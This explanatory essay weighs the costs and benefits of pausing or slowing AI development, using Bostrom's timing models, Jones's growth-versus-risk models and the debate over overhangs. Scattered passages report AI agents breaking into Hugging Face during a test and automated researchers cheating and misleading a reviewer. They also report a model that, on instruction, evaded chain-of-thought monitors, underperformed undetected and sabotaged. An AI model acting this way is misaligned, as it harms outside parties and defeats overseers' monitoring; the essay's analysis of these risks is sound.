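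OpenAI's figures give some support to the sceptics. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Benchmarks consist of problems that someone has already stated clearly, whereas a researcher must also decide which problems are worth solving. If AI improves much faster at solving problems than at choosing them, high benchmark scores will exaggerate how close it is to replacing researchers. Naam's point doesn't conflict with METR's finding, which concerns a different company. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) expresses a similar reservation about METR's evidence but still considers the finding significant.

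Surveyed experts expect the most capable systems much later than the companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, in 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could transform AI research long before it met that standard in law or accountancy, so the dates are weak evidence of when research might speed up. The experts also answered before the events of the summer, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that they are substantially underestimating progress.

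In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others take the faster possibility seriously. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. Two years is a long time to project a trend whose best-known measure has already reached its limit, but even if the projection is off by several years, that would still be well before 2050.

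### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the speed of research is the right thing to worry about. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose wide effects took decades to arrive. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and *diffusion*, the adoption of those products by people and organisations. A laboratory can improve its models in months, but a hospital adopting a product has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and change how it works.

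Factories took about forty years to get large gains from electric motors. Owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory floor around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI faces even stricter limits where mistakes are dangerous. They cite, among other examples, a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

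Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether greater intelligence would give AI power. They argue that people became powerful by building tools and institutions, and can use AI to strengthen both. An AI system gains influence over the world only where someone gives it access, so owners and regulators have many chances to restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which is society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. To counter AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rather improve email filters and account security than rely on every model to refuse to write them. They oppose attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands, because that would create single points of failure and reduce the number of people working on defences.

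This is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth. METR's findings fit it better than they might seem to, since most of the benchmark evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The most impressive recent results also come from such tasks. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since shortened the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, whereas doctors have no such program for checking a diagnosis.

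The argument is weaker when applied to the AI companies themselves. They adopt their own models first, and they don't need a hospital board or foreign regulator to approve their experiments. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, capability can rise quickly while the rest of the economy barely changes. The Hugging Face attack didn't depend on diffusion either, because the agents reached a company that had never agreed to take part in the test.

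Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack did little damage, and that better security would also protect Hugging Face against human criminals. That is a good reason to invest in resilience whatever the pace of research. But defences have to spread through thousands of organisations, many of which install security updates late or not at all. If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor think, defences will spread slowly too, and defenders will fall further behind if AI's ability to attack improves faster.

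## What does delay cost, and when is it worth paying?

If AI is advancing faster than people can learn to control it, slowing down would give them time to catch up. But people die every day of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Whether a delay is worth it depends on how many lives would be lost because of it and how much danger it would remove.

### The case for speed

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom (2026) begins his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those deaths. He responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who will certainly die of it later if he avoids surgery that might kill him at once. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

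Amodei, who hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, writes that he feels the urgency personally. He survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Some enthusiasts for technical progress defend speed in general. The forum post *Do you think fast progress is dangerous?* offers what it calls the seat belt test: "What if the seat belt had been invented ten years earlier?" Thousands of people would have lived. A reader replied that not all inventions are like seat belts, and that cars had been on the roads for decades before seat belts became common. The author agreed that safety technology should have come faster. Applied to AI, the test is a good argument for speeding up alignment research but a poor one for speeding up capabilities.

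The same author thinks one technology is unlikely to advance far beyond the rest, because inventions depend on earlier ones. The Romans, for example, could not have had a Manhattan Project. The argument usually holds, but AI research inside a few companies may be an exception.

Delay also prolongs poverty. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and more to gain, so they should generally want it sooner than comfortable people do. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off, as some philosophers do, has a further reason to hurry.

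### A break-even rule

Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as the risk it removes is worth more than the benefits it postpones. Rounded figures can illustrate this, though they are not a forecast. Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, and that superintelligence would either kill them all or prevent all 62 million deaths a year. Waiting a year costs 62 million lives. Each percentage point off the chance of everyone's death saves 82 million lives on average. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers that chance by

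62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points.

This slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because superintelligence saves nobody if it goes wrong. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a launch today has only an 80 per cent chance of saving those 62 million people, so the break-even figure falls to about 0.6 points.

If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the original figure would halve to 0.38 points. Most people who die are old, so each cure might add only a little more life, which would also lower the original figure. If preventing a death gave the average patient ten more years, and extinction took forty years from everyone, a year's delay would break even at 0.19 points.

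If cures spread slowly, the deaths caused by a delay are spread over many years, and ordinary medicine could prevent some of them. Suppose the cures reach a tenth of patients in the first year, two-tenths in the second and everyone by the tenth. A year's delay pushes the whole schedule back, so 6.2 million more people die each year for ten years, which is still 62 million in total. But if ordinary medicine would have found the same cures after five years, the total is only 31 million, and the break-even figure halves again.

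How fast the risk falls matters just as much. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains, the first year removes 2 percentage points, the second 1.8, and the tenth just under 0.8. The eleventh would remove about 0.7, so under the simple rule people should stop waiting after ten years. If each year removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk, even the first year of waiting would not be worthwhile.

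After those ten years, the chance that everyone dies would still be 7 per cent. Such a large risk is acceptable under the rule because extinction counts only as 8.2 billion deaths.

### Adding future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what follows if future people count as much as living ones. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that each could support about ten billion people. On those assumptions, every second's delay in settling the supercluster would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives, which looks like an overwhelming argument for haste.

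Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would lose a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom put the figure at over ten million. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. If only people alive today count, it has to lower the probability by about one in 130.

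That margin depends on valuing distant lives at nearly full weight. If a planner instead discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, an endless future is worth only as much as 100 years at today's value, and a percentage point of safety justifies about one year of delay instead of ten million. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because a person's suffering is no milder when it happens later. But governments routinely discount the future, and those that do can't consistently rely on Bostrom's figure.

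*Astronomical Waste* also argues for safety, but going slowly is safe only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise) as other threats. Over the next five years, he worries much less about these than about dangerous AI. But as a delay goes on, he expects the danger from AI to fall and the other dangers to rise until they are equal. He thinks that point is "decades and not centuries" away, and that waiting beyond it would be a mistake.

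AI systems just short of superintelligence could also make the wait more dangerous. Bostrom suggests in a 2026 paper that they might spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a major war. If so, pausing at a high level of capability carries a risk that an earlier pause would not.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger from AI against all other dangers combined. In this model, people should wait another year only if doing so raises the chance of surviving AI, proportionally, by more than that year's chance of disaster from everything else. If the other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure), another year's wait would have to raise the chance of surviving AI by more than 0.1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish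 people who want to survive should accept even more risk, which is worrying if they are the ones who decide.

### Counting only people alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and sets future generations aside. This surprised many readers, because he had done so much to make future generations central to the subject. But he had already written in his 2003 paper that someone concerned only with existing people must balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

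The simplest calculation in Bostrom's paper compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 more years on average without it and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

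which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people who want a slower pace are asking for "never", so his model of waiting is more useful. Let *p* be the risk of launching today and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the chance with it (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest expected life is

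(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

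In the model, it is best to launch immediately if waiting hardly reduces the risk, even when the risk is 50 per cent, because people keep dying in the meantime. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very quickly.

One simplification in the formula makes waiting look worse than it is. The formula turns an average of 40 remaining years into a 2.5 per cent chance of dying every year, whatever a person's age. Among 8.2 billion people, that would be 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because most people die late in life. With the real death rate, the wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years, and the wait for a 50 per cent risk rises from 9 years to 20. Both of the new waits are somewhat too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. A 5 per cent risk still gives no wait, but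 the short waits in the middle of the table result largely from the way the formula spreads deaths over a lifetime.

Bostrom also finds that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the centuries they might gain are worth less to them. Discounting at 3 per cent a year lengthens the 8-month wait to just over two and a half years. But if life after superintelligence would also be far better than life now, impatience can favour an earlier launch.

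Bostrom's practical advice comes from a model with two stages. In the first, nobody can yet build a superintelligence. In the second, somebody has a system ready and can choose to hold it back. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second stage, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow as the easier problems run out. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years just before deployment. For some, it is also best to hurry through the first stage, a combination he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

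The advice assumes that people can safely keep a finished system while they study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the question of releasing them had come up. If a far more capable system could break out in the same way, the danger would begin before Bostrom's pause, and hurrying to build that system would be a mistake.

He also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests. The risk could have any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20 per cent, and a second lowers it to about 12, even if nobody improves the system between tests. So it is better to decide in advance what evidence would justify a launch than to fix a date. But the calculation assumes that dangerous systems fail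 more often, and a dangerous system that recognises tests might pass them all.

### The replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall. He therefore claimed less than the heading Jack Clark of Anthropic gave his summary of the paper, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

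Olle Häggström thinks such disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. His paper *Full speed ahead!* argues that a researcher must answer for what he publishes now and what he leaves for a future that may never come. Häggström also objects that the model gives people long and pleasant lives but leaves out what they want. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though this is a guess, not a survey result. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree to the risk. That point is stronger, because Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

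Bostrom's surgical patient also differs from humanity because the patient both takes the risk and gets the benefit, whereas launching superintelligence would put healthy children at risk along with the dying. And humanity as a whole has no fatal illness, since new people replace those who die.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that delay causes no extra deaths if superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They think the sick have better chances with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical tasks. They also suggest preserving the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them, but nobody has revived a preserved brain, so this is a gamble too.

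The ordinary treatments are the stronger part of their answer, because every cure that arrives without superintelligence makes delay less harmful. Bostrom agrees in principle. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although one would change his results more than most of the assumptions he varies.

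### Televisions and cancer

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) first imagines an AI that makes people 10 per cent richer every year but has a 1 per cent annual chance of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains.

The best time to switch the AI off depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones (2025) says in a set of slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people who are already rich need more years to enjoy what they have. He measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and for an average American today it is about six. In his model, society should run the AI until that value reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 / 1 = 10.

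If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, people have to become 55 times richer before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses value faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic, people need to become only 57 per cent richer, so they should switch the AI off after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never switch the AI on.

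In a second version of the model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI, and then keep the AI for good. The table shows the highest risk they should accept, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate. A higher *γ* means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

| *γ* | 10% growth only | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
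| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would raise the limits in the first column only to 7.1 per cent for *γ* = 2 and 2.6 per cent for *γ* = 3. Longer lives raise them far more because, in Jones's phrase, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both can be counted in years of life, whether gained by escaping cancer or lost by being killed by AI. In this model, extra years don't lose value the way extra televisions do.

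For *γ* = 2 and infinite wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from about 30 per cent to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. Jones explains the increase with a simpler world in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling life expectancy there doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who wants to maximize total well-being would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction in exchange.

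*Astronomical Waste* also gives great weight to the future, yet it recommends almost unlimited caution. The two disagree because Jones's society must adopt the AI now or never, so refusing denies every later generation a longer life. In *Astronomical Waste*, waiting only postpones the benefits. If people can have the same cures after a safer launch, most of Jones's argument for taking a large risk no longer applies. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further work can't lower the risk.

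Houlden (2024), in ‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’, extended the model in this direction. Allowing for 2 per cent growth without AI weakened the case for accepting a high risk. In one example, it cut the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also modelled a pause during which the risk fell by 10 or 20 per cent a year, and initially found it worthwhile only if extra consumption kept much of its value or the planner discounted the future very little. A correction in 2025 added more cases in which a pause was best.

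### Where the answers diverge

The break-even point varies widely between people, which a single figure for the world does not show. Someone who cared only about their own survival would compare the fall in risk with their own chance of dying during the year. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, that chance is about 0.07 per cent, so almost any progress on safety would justify waiting. A patient with a 50 per cent chance of dying this year, facing a 20 per cent risk from AI, should not wait. They have an 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch today, but only a 50 per cent chance if they wait, even if a year's work removed the whole risk. In practice, people also care about the survival of others, such as a patient's grandchildren or a 20-year-old's sick parents.

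Some people don't want to live 1,400 years, because they think seventy or so make a full life and more would add little. If they are right, superintelligence offers less and the young have more to lose, so the best date for it is significantly later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

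People who agree about whose lives count may still disagree about how quickly the risk would fall, and nobody has measured that. Suppose Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two of alignment work, and two years would halve a 15 per cent risk. The delay would remove 7.5 percentage points of risk and do harm equivalent to about 1.5 points, so even someone who cared only about people alive today should accept it. Someone who expects no progress on alignment until a superintelligence exists would expect the same delay to bring no reduction in risk.

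It is also unclear whether money or numbers of deaths can represent the loss of humanity's future. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses American policymakers' value of about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent from Covid-19. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified even without counting future generations.

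This is a useful argument for a larger safety budget, but it doesn't establish how much risk to accept. The dollar value of a life is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for $10 million. Jones's 2023 model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He recognises that many people feel otherwise. A plague that killed one person in ten would leave survivors who could raise children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave no one.

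## What would extra time buy, and could slowing down backfire?

Waiting makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, such as a widely signed 2023 open letter, made little sense because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" He believes there is a good answer now.

### What people could have done in 2023

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now because current models misbehave in complicated ways that researchers can study. He calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking, so researchers had no dangerous system to examine. He compares trying to study dangerous behavior in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

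The July attack on Hugging Face supports him. Researchers in 2023 couldn't have watched 700 agents join an attack, because the models of the time couldn't carry one out. But the attack also exposed weak isolation and slow monitoring, which OpenAI could have worked on without better models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that adequate information security could take years to build. He thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and he would have paused immediately if the decision had been his.

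Governments also need years to build institutions. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. One participant, David Manheim, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small models quickly and test the most capable ones, perhaps by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Frontier development could stop until the agency was ready. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, quotes Manheim's warning: "We absolutely cannot delay responding".

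If governments had founded such an agency that autumn, it would have had well over two years of practice before the July attack. It might have spent much of that time writing rules for chatbots, since regulators knew no more than researchers about what the models of 2026 would do. But it would also have had trained inspectors and legal powers, which would have been useful whatever the models did.

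Amodei is therefore persuasive about experiments, but his question had other answers in 2023. He himself writes that society needs more time for public deliberation. When Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 statement by AI employees, it asked for tools to pace development "so society can prepare", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Legislators also needed time to prepare in 2023, although many would probably have wasted it while the danger seemed remote.

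### Safety research by machines

Some safety work is now so fast that a year sounds like a long time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models that anyone can download. The ten included deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document.

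For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's findings but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method itself.

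On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result).

A model that was honest 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards would score one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

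For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers received $150.

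The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources.

In another experiment, closer to what AI companies would need, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least on problems that people already know how to measure.

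Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the reported results came from cheating. However, these agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, and one that did might have succeeded.

A year-long pause seems unnecessary for failures like these, because two days of computing was enough. But the agents need chips and a good benchmark, and they can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last after a long period of further training on other tasks.

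More serious failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make each experiment take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Extra staff can't solve this completely. If a fix takes five experiments that each last a month, and researchers must see each result before designing the next, they need five months however many agents they have.

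People also need time to check alignment research done by AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Even if none of the automated researchers was trying to sabotage the work, they could produce a convincing case containing errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The company would then release a misaligned model while believing it was aligned.

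### Better models, but harder to read

Stopping development could also hold back safety research if researchers learn more from stronger models. Nora Belrose made this argument in the 2023 debate. She thought that alignment researchers needed advanced models to experiment on, and that earlier theoretical work, done without capable models to test, had led the field into dead ends.

Supporters of what Alexander calls a *surgical pause* accept much of this. Like Bostrom, they would pause late, but just before AI becomes dangerous rather than just before deployment. However, nobody knows where that point is. Campaigners may need years to win support for a pause, so they can't choose the month it begins. And if the world stops one step short of a dangerous system, a single developer who breaks the rules would have little left to do to build it.

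More capable models can also be harder to study. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and companies use other AI systems to check it for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" in the model's documentation, which is quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

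OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

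The same report describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good news if the monitors still detect as much as they used to, but if they rely on reasoning that has become less revealing, some of the drop may be misbehaviour they missed. The evasion tests don't settle this, because OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so the tests measure its ability to do so, not its inclination. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

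A slower pace would give them time to develop such methods before companies adopt designs that hide even more of a model's reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm over one of these designs, the looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more of its work before it produces any text. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist to lead an industry-wide standard.

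Safety research has needed both time and better models, but in late 2026 it probably needs time more. Researchers already have models that attack the wrong targets, cheat in experiments and evade monitors, and they can't yet fully explain or prevent any of this. The next generation would give them new behaviour to study before they understood the old. They would still have to test their methods on stronger models eventually, because a fix that works on Astra may fail on its successor.

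The evidence since 2023 hasn't clearly proved either side of the original debate right. Belrose saw companies' success in making language models behave as a sign that alignment was going well. Others replied that a model might be pleasant to the people who control it while secretly pursuing different goals. The agents in the July attack apparently wanted to learn how their test was scored, which looks more like an obsession with high marks than a hidden plan against humanity. That motive is less frightening, but it was still enough to make them break into another company.

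### How a pause could cause a jump

An *overhang* is a stock of chips or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose a company uses all of its 100,000 chips for its largest training run, and its supply doubles every year. Without a pause, it trains models on 200,000 chips after one year, 400,000 after two and 800,000 after three, and its engineers can study each model before building the next.

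Now suppose that a three-year pause forbids larger training runs but lets companies keep buying chips. The company still has 800,000 chips at the end. If it uses them all at once, its next run is eight times the size of the last, and nobody has built or studied models of the sizes in between. Alexander's summary calls such a pause counterproductive, because engineers can find and fix problems more safely when progress is gradual.

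The pause in this example makes the next step in AI capability larger, though AI is never more capable than it would have been on the same date without the pause. The larger step could be worth accepting if researchers learned a great deal in those three years, but if they learned little, the pause would have made things worse.

Governments could avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If they let the permitted size of a training run double every six months after the pause, the company's position would change like this:

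| Years after the pause ends | Chips the company owns | Chips it may use in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 400,000 |
| 2 | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 6.4 million | 6.4 million |

No training run would be more than twice the size of the one before. But undoing the effects of a three-year pause would take another three years, and for most of that time the company would own far more chips than it was allowed to use. Its managers would have a strong reason to lobby for a faster schedule or to cheat.

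Governments could also limit the production of chips, or companies might buy fewer if they couldn't use them for larger models. That drop in demand is uncertain, because companies would still want chips to run their existing models for customers. Better chips would also make those models more useful during the pause, by letting them work longer on each problem at the same cost. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years, a rate that would produce a sixteenfold increase in a decade.

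Better training methods are harder to control than chips. If training efficiency doubled every year, after three years 100,000 chips would be enough to train a model that once needed 800,000. To hold capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the limit on chips throughout the pause.

In 2023, Alexander thought a pause might slow the search for better methods only slightly. A rule that stopped only large training runs would leave thousands of AI researchers free to look for more efficient methods. They would find it harder to tell which methods work at full scale, but developers could still use some of their discoveries once the pause ended. This problem could be worse now, because AI does a growing share of AI research.

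### Who gains when careful developers stop?

A pause that binds only careful developers can hand the lead to careless ones, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its pledge. Suppose that the leading company would build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that a year's pause for safety work would cut this to 6 per cent. A careless rival would run a 30 per cent risk. Without the pause, the leader is certain to finish first. With it, the rival overtakes with probability *q*, and the risk to everyone becomes

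6(1 − *q*) + 30*q* per cent.

This is below 10 per cent only if *q* is less than one in six. So unless the leader is fairly confident of keeping its lead, pausing may do more harm than good, even though it makes the leader's own system safer.

The surgical pause is meant to solve this problem by using up only part of a company's lead. A company two years ahead could stop for one year and still finish first. But companies don't know exactly how far ahead they are. If the real lead were six months, a year's pause would put the rival six months in front.

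Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that AI development would move elsewhere even if whole countries paused. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, sometimes remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and rival governments would invest more to catch up. Badly written rules could similarly shift development within a country, by binding companies that admit they are trying to build superintelligence while sparing those that say they are only making useful tools.

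Some of Belrose's critics said she was attacking the wrong proposal, because they wanted a temporary national pause as a first step towards international rules. She replied that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't ensure that those rules will follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than none if they never came. The question remains open because the pauses of 2026 were decisions by individual companies, and most lasted only weeks.

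Authoritarian states raise the same problem on a larger scale. Amodei believes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work while the United States keeps its lead in AI. But if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead shrinks. He can be right only if the United States can lose some of its lead and still stay ahead, or if something slows China as well, such as a shortage of chips or an agreement that both sides can verify.

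The companies that restart after a long pause may also differ from the ones that stopped. In 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI development was going fairly well, and that a pause would be like drawing again at random from the ways it could go. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to him, called this silly because people want a pause in order to improve the situation. In the comments on the reply, Leicht accepted the criticism as fair but doubted that the industry's present companies and finances would survive a pause. If he is right, careful developers could go bankrupt during it, and their chips and staff might end up with a government or a less scrupulous buyer.

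### Wasted time

A pause may also achieve nothing. The organisers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend a six-month pause, even though thousands of people had just asked for one. Most participants thought AI companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models. A company could therefore do its usual preparation during the pause and start training the day it ended, without losing any time or doing any extra safety work.

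Long pauses have a different weakness, which is that they could make people complacent. If no new models appeared for two years and the existing ones caused no disaster, politicians would turn to other problems, and a safety team would find it harder to justify its budget. Good test results could have the same effect, particularly if they came from an automated researcher whose work nobody had checked.

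A pause might also prevent the small disasters that make people take the danger seriously. Amodei names the July attack as one of two things that convinced him of the need for pacing. But this is a weak reason to keep building stronger models. People would keep using the existing ones, which can cause plenty of incidents and would probably do less damage than stronger ones would.

Developers are less likely to waste extra time if they have to finish a specific piece of work before they can continue. In August 2026, after strengthening its security rules, OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs for Astra on hold until it had moved them to better-protected systems, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work. This gave its engineers a reason to make the improvements quickly. But OpenAI set the standard and decided when it had met it. The better security also didn't establish whether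 Astra's aims were safe, which no existing test can do.

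## Should superintelligence be forbidden or put off for years?

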